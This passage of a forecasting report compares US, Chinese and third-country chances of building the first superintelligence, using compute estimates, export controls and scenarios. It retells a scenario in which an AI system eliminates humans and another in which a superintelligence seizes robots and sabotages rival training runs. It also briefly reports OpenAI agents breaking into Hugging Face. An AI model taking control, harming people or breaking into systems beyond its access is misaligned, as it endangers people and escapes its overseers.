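These estimates support the AI Futures Project's forecast that Chinese chipmaking wouldn't matter much by 2027, although the group stressed a different bottleneck, the machines that print the finest circuits. The group also estimated that sanctions raise Chinese companies' compute costs by about 60%, which these figures suggest is out of date. Epoch assumes prices of $20,000 for Huawei's best 2026 chip and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the Nvidia chip provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar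 as the Huawei chip. The two provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for some tasks.

Smuggling fills much of the shortfall. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute there. This figure combines two estimates, one based on reports of chips leaving legal supply chains and the other on the number and size of dealers inside China. The 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because nobody knows what fraction of the smuggling is detected.

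By the same figures, China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, out of about 22 million worldwide. Including smuggled chips, China's share was about 7% if smuggling was at the bottom of the range and about 13% if it was at the top. Even the higher figure is far below the United States' share.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which the estimates for chips inside China leave out. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that a machine's location doesn't show who is using it. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If chips inside China are 10% of the world's total, adding the rented ones would raise its share to about 13%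 at the end of 2026 and 15% a year later. The essay's original figure may therefore be too high for the compute inside China but about right for all the compute China can use. However, a secret national project could hardly do its most sensitive work on American chips in a foreign data centre, such as one in Malaysia.

### What the export controls now allow

The United States loosened its chip export policy in January 2026 and tightened it later in the year. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips and began judging each application separately. One condition in the Federal Register caps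 shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to American customers.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that the official overseeing the bureau pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Large sales would matter, because an H200 has about as much computing power as an H100, and 880,000 of them would match the computing power of all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. But a licence doesn't guarantee a sale. Beijing restricted imports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, after Washington allowed its sale again in 2025.

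The later rules dealt with Chinese companies' operations abroad. The lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) describe guidance from 31 May, which clarified that companies with headquarters or a parent company in China need a licence for advanced chips wherever they are. A rule from 16 November extended the controls to rented computing. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send chips to any data centre that will give these companies more computing power than about 750 H100s. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, so this limit is low. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

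The November rule took effect on the 19th, according to EconoTimes (*U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). Data centres that already serve these companies have 90 days to get a licence, so nobody can yet say how much compute China will lose. Strict enforcement could cut off most of the quarter of its compute that China was expected to rent. But the AI Futures Project thought enforcement was also the weak point of the earlier controls. It put the bureau's budget at only $200 million and thought a few hundred million more could decide the race.

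### Money for the next generation of chips

Global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. At that rate, the chips in use today will make up less than a third of the total in a year. The ability to afford the next generation of chips therefore matters more than past purchases.

The AI Futures Project cited reports that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. At prices 60% higher, that buys roughly a sixth as much compute, so the gap would last and perhaps widen. The *US vs China* dashboard puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. That 23-to-1 ratio probably exaggerates the gap in chip spending because it leaves out state funding. Epoch AI also estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much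 from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

### How far apart the models are

Chinese models seem to be less far behind than they would be if compute decided everything. DeepSeek has 1% of the world's compute, and the essay gave the leading American project 10–15%. Under the conversion above, that difference would mean a lag of 12 to 14 months. The measured gap is much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute's July estimate was four to seven months, and Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the frontier.

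Neither figure compares the two countries' best AI on all kinds of tasks. Epoch's covers open models from any country, and the institute tested only cyber tasks. Still, both are close to the three to six months in *AI 2027*, and Chinese companies have apparently stayed this close without pooling their chips in a national project. Leaked ideas and copying probably explain part of the difference, and smuggled and rented chips another part. Copying can keep a company within a few months of the leader, but it helps less with overtaking.

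The gap looks even smaller on Arena, where users vote on models' answers. The *US vs China* dashboard, citing Stanford's AI Index, puts the best American model 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one in early 2026, down from 17.5–31.6 points in early 2023. But a lead in points can't be converted into a lead in months. If both models answer everyday questions well, users may hardly notice that one is much better at difficult research.

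These comparisons can't include unreleased models. The real gap is the public gap plus the time American laboratories hold back their best models, minus the time Chinese laboratories hold back theirs. Suppose Chinese models are four months behind in public, and the leading American laboratory waits five months before releasing a model while its Chinese rival waits one. The Chinese laboratory is then eight months behind. If the waits are reversed, the two laboratories are level.

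An American laboratory close to superintelligence could delay releasing its model in order to use it for its own research, protect it from theft and spend longer on safety tests. Chinese companies that publish their models' weights to win users have less reason to delay, though this would not apply to a secret state project. The true American lead is therefore probably somewhat longer than the gap between released models, but nobody outside the laboratories can say by how much.

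### Whether a company or the government would lead

Metaculus forecasters give a government project an 11% chance, which suggests that an American-led superintelligence would probably belong to a company. In December 2024, 69 people had already given a 12% chance on the site's similar question about a "nationalized organization".

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gives a much higher figure, from a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They estimated the probability that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to make research on AI algorithms ten times faster, a milestone that should come well before superintelligence. Their average was 34%, assuming that someone in the United States builds this system first, and by the end of 2035. The experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%.

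Under the strict definition used, the government led the project only if it decided when to start and stop developing the model and also acquired the finished system. A president who got daily reports on a company's training run and could order it to stop would not count as leading the project unless the government also acquired the model.

Before giving their final answers, the participants saw data on 35 American technologies. The organisers had sorted these into five reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble advanced AI in some way, and worked out how often the government had led the project.

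| Reference class | Government-led |
|---|---|
| Very large projects, costing over 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious goals in science and engineering | 63% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies, which spread across the economy | 40% |
| Earlier advances in AI | 23% |

The organisers' statistical tool gave a 59% chance of a government-led project when every class had equal weight, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, most only slightly. Their caution seems reasonable, because each class contains few technologies and the most similar class, earlier AI, has the lowest share of government-led projects. Private companies are also already paying for frontier AI, whereas the government often leads very large projects because nobody else will fund them.

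The participants thought the most likely kind of government project was a consortium of several laboratories, at 14%, followed by a contract with a single company, at 9%. They gave 4% to a government laboratory, 4% to nationalising a company partway through the project, and 3% to legal compulsion. So even a government project would probably depend on the same companies' researchers and chips. If there were a government project, the participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it.

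The workshop's estimate is hard to reconcile with Metaculus's. If the United States has an 80% chance of being first, the workshop's 34% works out to 27% overall, more than twice what Metaculus gives government projects in all countries combined. The milestones differ, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The workshop participants were very unsure, with an average 90% interval from 11% to 61%, so Metaculus's figure is just inside their range.

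A company that builds the first powerful AI might not control it for long. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire such a system after a company had built it and its strategic importance was clear. The workshop would count this as a private project, but the government could be in charge by the time the system, or a successor, became superintelligent.

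## How China could come first

America's advantage in chips is large today, and most of the ways China could overcome it would take years. China could pool its companies' chips, copy American models, build a chip industry that doesn't need foreign suppliers, or fight a war over Taiwan that cuts off America's supply. The odds depend on how many months each of these would gain China, and whether China could do it before someone builds a superintelligence.

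### Pooling China's chips in one project

The AI Futures Project assumed that China would pool its chips and still expected an American lead. Pooling alone would put China ahead only if the leading American company had unusually few chips.

杨 (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an article in a Communist Party journal, counts China's long-standing "whole-nation system" among its strengths in AI, because it lets the state concentrate resources on one field and avoid duplicated work. Xi Jinping also called for a "whole-of-nation" approach at his first formal meeting with ministers in 2026, as TechRadar reported in *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity*. But in the same speech he warned provincial governments against reckless spending. Earlier spending had left national data centres with idle computing power, and the authorities have begun selling the surplus. They would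 probably not be selling it if they were about to gather the country's chips into one project, unless the idle chips were too old or too scattered to be useful.

The AI news site Transformer found no concerted move by Beijing to centralise compute. Its article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also describes an earlier false alarm. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

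Pooling also works for China only if the United States doesn't do the same. The United States has about seven times as much compute, so if it responded by merging its own companies' projects, the Chinese project would be nearly as outmatched as before.

### Copying American models

A Chinese project could get an exact copy of an American model by stealing its weights. It could also use distillation, which means training its own model to imitate the American model's answers. To collect those answers, it would open many accounts and send the American model a large number of questions. Distillation usually produces an approximation of the original.

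Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says distillation is already common. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation and of using American models as tools in their own research. It cites a former researcher at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who called distillation a shortcut that lets Chinese companies avoid investing in their own data.

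If distillation works well, Chinese models should stay close behind American ones even with far fewer chips, and so far they have. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two to three while Washington tightened its chip controls. Most estimates of the current gap are larger. Asia Society takes the narrowing as evidence that denying China chips doesn't preserve a lead, but it also fits Anthropic's view that the lead would grow if Washington also stopped Chinese labs from distilling American models.

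Overtaking is harder, because distillation teaches a model what another model can already do. The leading laboratory can also prevent distillation by keeping its best system to itself. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to selected partners only, so Chinese companies had few opportunities to distil it. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June Jie Tang, a cofounder of the Chinese company Z.ai, said China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. Matching Mythos by then would be better evidence of independent ability than matching a public chatbot.

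China could catch up at once by stealing the weights of the leading American model. The security company Recorded Future (2025) considers it almost certain that China will keep using economic espionage and recruiting foreign talent to advance its AI, and few people think that American laboratories could keep out a determined state. But China would then have to improve the model with its own chips. If AI systems do most of the research by then, and China's project has half as much compute as the American leader, it could run half as many AI researchers and give them half as much compute for experiments. Under the earlier formula for the value of researchers and chips, it would progress at half the speed and soon fall behind again unless it kept stealing.

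Timing is a problem for the thief too. In one branch of *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025), a scenario by a member of the team behind *AI 2027*, Chinese spies get the exact algorithms and code behind an American breakthrough. They can't repeat the training run, which took more than six months and used data from a huge number of customers. They have broken into many of the data centres around the world that serve those customers, but not into the more secure ones where the company develops its models, so they can't quickly steal the weights until the company releases the model. By then the company is already developing the next one.

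Theft counts toward China coming first only if it happens before an American project builds a superintelligent system. If Chinese spies steal the system after that, the American project was still first.

### Chinese chips and Chinese electricity

With enough time, China might not need American chips or models. But Yang (杨) admits that foreign suppliers still control the high-end chips China needs for training, and lists other problems, including immature Chinese software and too few people in basic research. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Huawei's output would still grow, but more slowly than Nvidia's.

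The hardest part is lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print older generations of chips, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, print the most advanced. In 2023 a Shanghai company announced a DUV machine of a kind that ASML had built in 2008, so romeo estimates that China was about 15 years behind. In his scenario, China moves twice as fast as ASML did, and later four times as fast, because it can take apart ASML's machines, hire its former employees and spend much more. China then mass-produces chips with its own EUV machines in the first half of 2031.

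That was his median forecast when he wrote the scenario. After talking to experts, he now puts those dates at about his 30th percentile, so he thinks there is roughly a 70% chance that China will take longer.

Software may be easier to fix. In 2026 Chinese researchers released AscendGYM, a benchmark that should make it easier to use AI to write kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. Kernels are the small programs that carry out a chip's basic operations. Clark suggests in *Import AI 482* that this will help China do its own form of recursive self-improvement. Better kernels would also get more out of the chips China already has.

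Electricity is China's clearest advantage. 杨 points to the world's largest power industry and to China's lead in renewable generation and long-distance transmission. In romeo's scenario, China has about five times the energy of the United States around 2029 and about a fifth of the compute. Cheap power lets China run less efficient chips in larger numbers, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. The advantage grows once chips are plentiful in both countries and American companies are waiting for power stations.

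Beijing seems willing to accept less compute now in exchange for independence later. In 2026 a commenter on the LessWrong essay *China won't win the AI race* noted that China had so far refused Nvidia's H200 chips, although Washington was willing to allow their sale. Chinese companies have been less patient. Anthropic quotes an executive at a big Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed worries that imports would slow China's own industry. Turning the chips down makes sense if superintelligence is ten years away, but could be a serious mistake if it is three years away.

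### A war over Taiwan

A blockade or invasion of Taiwan would hurt the United States more than China in one respect, because American companies depend on TSMC's chips and China has already lost legal access to the best of them. In romeo's scenario, China blockades the island in late 2034 after discovering American sabotage of its data centres. By then TSMC and others have moved a lot of production to the United States, but the blockade still cuts the supply of new American AI chips by 40%. The 40% figure is a guess made for a story, and the scenario doesn't include a probability of a blockade.

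The effect on the American lead depends heavily on how much production has moved. Suppose American compute normally grows 3.3-fold a year, the recent rate for the world. If the supply of new chips fell by 40%, American compute would grow about 2.4-fold instead. After a year, the United States would have lost a little under two months of progress, using the same conversion from compute to months as before. With no new chips at all, it would lose about six months, which is more than most estimates of the current gap between the two countries' models.

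A blockade would do the most damage in the next few years, while TSMC still makes most of its best chips in Taiwan. China would probably also lose most of its supply of smuggled chips, as well as the chips it rents abroad. Existing American data centres would keep running, and Washington might take over American companies' AI projects. The war could also turn nuclear. Beijing seems unlikely to take these risks to gain a few months in AI unless it already believed that superintelligence was close. If it went to war for some other reason, the shortage of chips might delay superintelligence everywhere, which would give China's own chip industry more time.

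### Why the arrival date matters most

These routes work on different schedules. Copying is possible now but mostly keeps China in second place. Pooling might take about a year. A chip industry that can rival TSMC's would take until the 2030s at the earliest, and the AI Futures Project expects China to be in a strong position if AI starts improving itself that late. Any estimate of China's chances therefore depends on a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. One way to combine the two is to divide the future into periods and add up China's chances in each:

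P(China is first) = sum over all periods of P(ASI arrives in that period) × P(China is ahead, given that ASI arrives then)

The inputs in this example are invented. They assume that ASI arrives at some point, and that China's chance of being ahead rises from 5% in an early period to 20% in a middle period and 40% in a late one. Two forecasters agree on this but disagree about when ASI will arrive.

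| Period | China ahead, if ASI arrives then | Forecaster A: ASI arrives then | A's contribution | Forecaster B: ASI arrives then | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 40% | 2% | 15% | 0.75% |
| Middle | 20% | 35% | 7% | 30% | 6% |
| Late | 40% | 25% | 10% | 55% | 22% |
| Total | | 100% | 19% | 100% | about 29% |

The forecasters differ by ten percentage points on China's chance of coming first, though they don't disagree about anything in China itself. Even A, who expects ASI fairly soon, places more than half of China's chance in the late period.

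The example also shows roughly how much each route matters. If better spying doubled China's chance in the early period to 10%, A's total would rise by two points and B's by less than one. If strict export controls instead kept China's chance in the late period down to 20%, A's total would fall to 14% and B's to about 18%. If China's chances didn't improve over time, the date would matter little, and A and B would give nearly the same answer.

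The totals cover only who builds the first ASI, so they include Chinese projects that then lose control of it.

People who disagree about export controls often disagree about when superintelligence will arrive. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* recounts this point from a Foreign Affairs article by Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman. Selling China chips gives away the advantage that counts if superintelligence is close, but keeping China as a customer might be worth more if progress is about to level off.

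### A scenario in which China wins

The second half of *A 2032 Takeoff Story* is the fullest account of a Chinese victory. In the story, AI fully automates coding at American AI companies in January 2033. The story then splits into two branches, depending on how fast takeoff is.

In the fast branch, AI systems soon do all the research at the leading American company. They invent a method that learns from about a thousand times less data, and within months the company has a superintelligence, which leaves China no time to catch up. The company tries to train the system to love humanity, but that love doesn't last and the system eventually gets rid of humans, so this report classes the outcome as misaligned.

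In the slow branch, the breakthrough is a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job and share what they learn. Progress then depends on how much work they do in the world, and China has more robots for them to work with. In 2032 it has about 200 million, compared with 40 million in the United States. China uses these robots to build chip factories. By early 2034 it can make the equivalent of an Nvidia H100 for $500 and sell it to Chinese AI companies at cost, while American companies pay $2,500.

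China and the United States slow each other's AI programmes through sabotage, but China fully automates AI research in late 2034. It has a superintelligence by June 2035, with the United States four months behind. Progress is so fast by then that a four-month lead is decisive. The Chinese system takes charge of nearly a billion robots, builds a missile defence that can stop nuclear weapons, and wrecks the American training runs. The United States surrenders, and the outcome counts as Chinese-led because the system remains loyal to the Chinese leadership.

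The author pairs a Chinese victory with successful alignment, though he doesn't think China is better at keeping control of AI. His reason is that a slow takeoff gives China time to catch up in compute and gives researchers time to solve the alignment problem. A fast takeoff makes control harder and favours whoever starts with more compute, which is the United States. If he is right, China coming first and the builder keeping control tend to happen in the same futures, so a Chinese-led outcome is somewhat more likely than multiplying their overall chances would suggest.

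China's lead in compute is less certain in the slow branch than it looks, because only one of the scenario's two sets of figures supports it. In the first set, China's chip output in 2031 is half that of the Western supply chain after adjusting for quality. By early 2034, Chinese output has grown eightfold and Western output fourfold, which makes them equal, but the West would still have more chips in total because it made more in earlier years. In the second set, the United States spends two to three times as much as China on chips that cost five times as much, so China gets 1.7 to 2.5 times as many. Without a lead in compute, the branch depends more on robots and on AI learning mainly from what it does in the world.

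He wrote the scenario over three Sundays and calls it "not very well-researched", but he also says it is a very central story of how he expects AI to go. He gives no odds for either branch.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper covers a much earlier date because the company expects transformative AI by 2028. In its first scenario, the US government stops chip smuggling, cuts off Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad, and punishes distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing. In the second scenario, the US government leaves these loopholes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China also adopts AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap systems to much of the world.

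China isn't ahead on model capability in either scenario. The paper's introduction warns of Chinese companies "even overtaking America", but the second scenario describes a close race with the United States still in front. That scenario is therefore weak evidence that China might build the first superintelligence by 2028, even if American policy is lax. It does suggest that China could gain a lot of power from second place.

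A lead of 12 to 24 months also looks optimistic. Anthropic cites a study projecting that the United States will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if controls get stricter. If the leading projects differed by that much, the same rough conversion would give a lead of about 12.5 months. A 24-month lead would require a hundredfold compute advantage, or a large American lead in algorithms on top of the elevenfold one in compute.

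Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it competes with Chinese laboratories, sells models that it says they copy, and would benefit if its rivals had fewer chips. This isn't a reason to reject its figures, and Epoch AI's independent estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is close to the one it cites. But Anthropic designed the scenarios to show lawmakers what happens if they do or don't adopt the policies it wants. It doesn't give a probability for either scenario, or include one in which stricter controls fail.

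### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

All of this assumes that somebody in China wants to build a superintelligence, and many people who study China doubt that its government does. Its main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through the economy and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, as Transformer points out. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the site that the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. In her introduction to Di in *China’s AI Strategy*, Rebecca Arcesati of the German research institute MERICS contrasts a "messianic pursuit of superintelligence" in the United States with a more pragmatic leadership in Beijing.

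Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic. The funding doesn't seem to have shaped the article's conclusion, since the article criticises the race narrative that Anthropic has helped to spread.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin argues that breakthroughs need physical experiments, which take time, so takeoff won't be fast enough to give anyone a decisive advantage. He says America spends over a trillion dollars a year on AI and China spends $50–80 billion, but their results differ by about 2%. If he is right about takeoff, being first matters less, but China is more likely to be first.

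The government's position has shifted a little. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says that China will "explore pathways" toward AGI, and lists this separately from its plans for large general-purpose models. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but not convinced it will change everything. She traces the interest to scientists who have gradually won over officials. One of these scientists, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a meeting Xi chaired.

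Contrary to the common view in Silicon Valley, many of these scientists expect AGI to come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world, so they work on robots and on models that predict how the world will respond to an action. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou found the same approach at China's leading state-funded AI institutes. Qian thinks researchers choose it partly because they believe in it and partly because they are short of chips. If robots and factories, where China is strong, matter more than compute, China is more likely to come first. The approach is also slower, so if it is right, superintelligence will probably arrive in the later periods, when China's chances are better anyway.

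Company leaders sound more like their American rivals. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet ASI. By June 2026, the South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026) was describing Chinese developers' efforts to close the gap in self-improving AI.

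A company that automates its own research to save money could get close to superintelligence without planning to, whatever it calls the work. MiniMax, which Chinese competitors see as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute says its system found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days, and that it trains models on records of their own work. Qian observes that neither used the term "recursive self-improvement".

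The clearest sign that the Party is thinking about superintelligence came in November 2026, when its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the article may reflect only the journal's own view, and some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst". The article also doesn't call for slower development.

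Other official statements combine warnings with the same refusal to slow down. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026), a commentary on the journal's website, discussed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July and concluded that China should govern AI better but must not refuse to develop it. Also in July, Xi called for safeguards against losing control of AI, according to Meta.mk's *Си ја гледа Кина како лидер на новиот глобален поредок*. In September the minister of state security listed six risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime, but Beijing rejected American calls to slow down, according to Rao (2026) in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. The government adviser Gao Wen says in sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* that restrictions should apply only to systems that could exceed their design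 limits or change their own goals. Read broadly, that could cover any system that can improve itself.

If China's leadership came to believe in an intelligence explosion, it might start racing, or it might clamp down. An opinion article in the New York Times in November predicted that China would panic about AI and restrain its own companies. *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI*, in the state-run Global Times, dismissed this as fiction. That reply is evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to think, but not of what it would do if it feared losing control of a system.

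China's intentions probably matter more in the early period than in the late one. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence soon has little reason to merge its companies' projects, and even less to fight a war over chips. It would still build power stations, robots and chip factories for ordinary economic reasons, so it would have them ready by the mid-2030s if it changed its mind.

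## Why other countries are given a small share

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an "AI middle power" as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can still influence how companies deploy their models. Most rich countries fit this description. Using Epoch AI's database of notable models, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. A third country would therefore have to start competing in frontier AI before it could lead the development of superintelligence.

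### What a third country would need

Leicht (2026) estimates in *The Moonshot* that building a frontier developer outside the two leading countries would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-generation chips and the data centres to house them, which would need 5–6 gigawatts of power. Another $65 billion would go on staff, and $80 billion on compensation and subsidies to keep voters and local industries from turning against the project. He says his chip figures might be off by a lot, but thinks they are the right order of magnitude.

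The total comes to $125 billion a year. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* forecasts that five American technology companies will spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, an average of more than $140 billion each. Even a public project this large would therefore add roughly one competitor the size of those American companies.

Besides money, the project would need people who know how to train frontier models. Leicht would hire about 150 senior researchers and 3,000 technical staff, largely from American laboratories, and he admits this is a mostly legal form of industrial espionage. Hiring them will work less well as the laboratories keep more secrets from their own employees and AI agents do more of the research. The project would also need its own AI agents, and until it built them it would have to rent agents from the companies it was trying to catch up with.

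The US government could also cut off the chips. In June 2026 it used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 because of domestic cybersecurity worries, and allies lost access as a side effect. Leicht expects similar controls on chips if American officials begin to take a foreign project seriously. He proposes that the project's members threaten to withhold things American chipmaking depends on, such as ASML's lithography machines, which would also give Nvidia a reason to lobby for the project. He calls this a highly risky bet, because the members would be using most of their bargaining power on one project.

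If everything went well, the project might deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch. A project launched in early 2027 would then catch up with the leaders in early 2029, leaving it roughly a year to overtake them before the date that Metaculus's medians imply for superintelligence.

### The strongest candidates

| Candidate | Leading developer | Compute | Role in the chip supply chain |
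|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns | OpenAI has paused a large project | Arm's chip designs |
| France and the EU | Mistral | 44 MW site near Paris, 200 MW planned across Europe by 2027 | ASML's lithography machines |
| Gulf states | None near the frontier | 1,000 MW planned in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI | Little |
| South Korea | None near the frontier | No site among the largest | Memory chips |
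| Japan | None near the frontier | No site among the largest | Materials and equipment |
| India | Sarvam | No site among the largest | Little |

Mistral, a French company, is probably the best-known independent developer in these countries. NVIDIA, its supplier, says 18,000 GB200 systems are already running at Mistral's site in Bruyères-le-Châtel. Seven banks lent $830 million for 13,800 newer chips there, according to Linklaters, the law firm that advised them. w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) describes a further site, of 10 MW, that will run models but not train them.

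These are large sums for a European start-up, but Amazon runs a data centre for Anthropic with a capacity of about 1,037 MW, almost 24 times that of Mistral's main site. It is the largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Under the report's earlier conversion from compute to months, a gap of that size would put Mistral more than 16 months behind, and Anthropic has other data centres too. Leicht writes that neither Mistral nor the Canadian company Cohere has come anywhere near the frontier.

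The gap isn't about to close. Of the AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks, the five largest today and the five largest planned for completion by 2028 are all American. Epoch AI includes smaller sites in its search abroad than in the United States, so its coverage doesn't explain the pattern. BloombergNEF's *AI data center build advances at full speed* reports 15.9 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds under construction in the United States, compared with 2.9 gigawatts in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined.

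Britain has researchers but lacks the electricity. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reported that OpenAI paused its British project because of high energy costs. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has plenty of energy and money but no leading laboratory. Its flagship project, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI and others.

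War has made the Gulf a less attractive place for AI data centres. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports that Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and that Iran's military named Stargate as a target in a video in April. The UAE is now splitting its planned 5-gigawatt campus into smaller sites with air defences. This protects the chips but makes them less useful for the largest training runs, which work best when the chips are close together.

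South Korea and Japan have more power to slow an American project than to build their own, because chipmakers need their memory, materials and equipment. But both rely on American security guarantees, which makes them reluctant to use that power. India has released Sarvam AI, and Germany has released an open model called Soofi. GovInsider's *In a two-horse AI race, not hitching a ride* (2026) describes both as attempts to build models that countries can trust and control. It also reports Singapore's conclusion that competing on raw computing power would be a distraction.

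### Why 18% of the chips isn't an 18% chance

Countries other than the United States and China have received about 18% of the AI compute added since 2022. A single project with all of that compute would match the leading American company, but dozens of countries share it, and many of the chips serve foreign firms.

A data centre in Portugal could raise the country's share of the world's compute a good deal without giving its government an AI project. According to Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* (2026), the company Nscale owns the AI chips there, and Microsoft uses them. The site has about 32,000 H100-equivalents now and could have 472,000 by the third quarter of 2027. Epoch AI notes that even the projects Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", which made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, seem to belong mostly to companies.

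Suppose the best-placed third country has a quarter of the 18%, and foreign companies use half of its chips. If its government pooled all the rest, the national project would have 2.25% of the world's compute. An American leader with 15% would be about ten months ahead on compute alone.

### Routes that could still work

A coalition could solve part of this problem. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely members. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably, since Washington could offer each of them data centres and exemptions from export controls to stay out. He would therefore make members irrevocably commit most of their money and infrastructure in advance. But he doesn't expect governments to agree, and concludes that "in the real world, none of this will happen". Another Fable-style shutdown might persuade some of them, though probably too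 slowly if superintelligence is only three or four years away.

A leading American laboratory could also move abroad. The research group Forethought recounts that the US government threatened to destroy Anthropic in a dispute over mass surveillance, which might give a laboratory a motive to leave. The laboratory's researchers could move fairly easily, but its data centres couldn't, and the government could use export controls to keep the model's weights in the country. The company would have to move well before officials thought it was close to superintelligence.

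Stolen or openly released weights would help a third country less than they would help China, which has more chips for improving a model. Everyone, including the leaders, can use open weights, so releasing them makes the followers more capable without putting any of them ahead.

A host government might instead seize the data centres on its territory. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will have about 2 million H100-equivalents when it is finished, more than any American site has today. If the world's total keeps growing at its recent rate, that would be less than 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026, and a smaller share later. The UAE would get the chips without the people who train OpenAI's models. It might get a copy of a model's weights, if OpenAI kept them on the site and didn't manage to delete them. It would lose its supply of new chips (reported agreements allow about 100,000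 a year) and perhaps American protection from Iran. Seizing a system that was already superintelligent might look worth those losses, but a company would have good reason to keep such a system in its home country.

The last route is that accidents or public anger stop both American and Chinese projects, and a third country hires their researchers and continues the work. But Washington and Beijing would have little reason to stop their own companies and then let another country build superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the two countries lead a coalition and verify that nobody else is advancing either. A third country would therefore need both governments to impose a halt at home but fail to enforce it abroad, and it would have to obtain chips despite their monitoring.

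### Whose superintelligence would it be?

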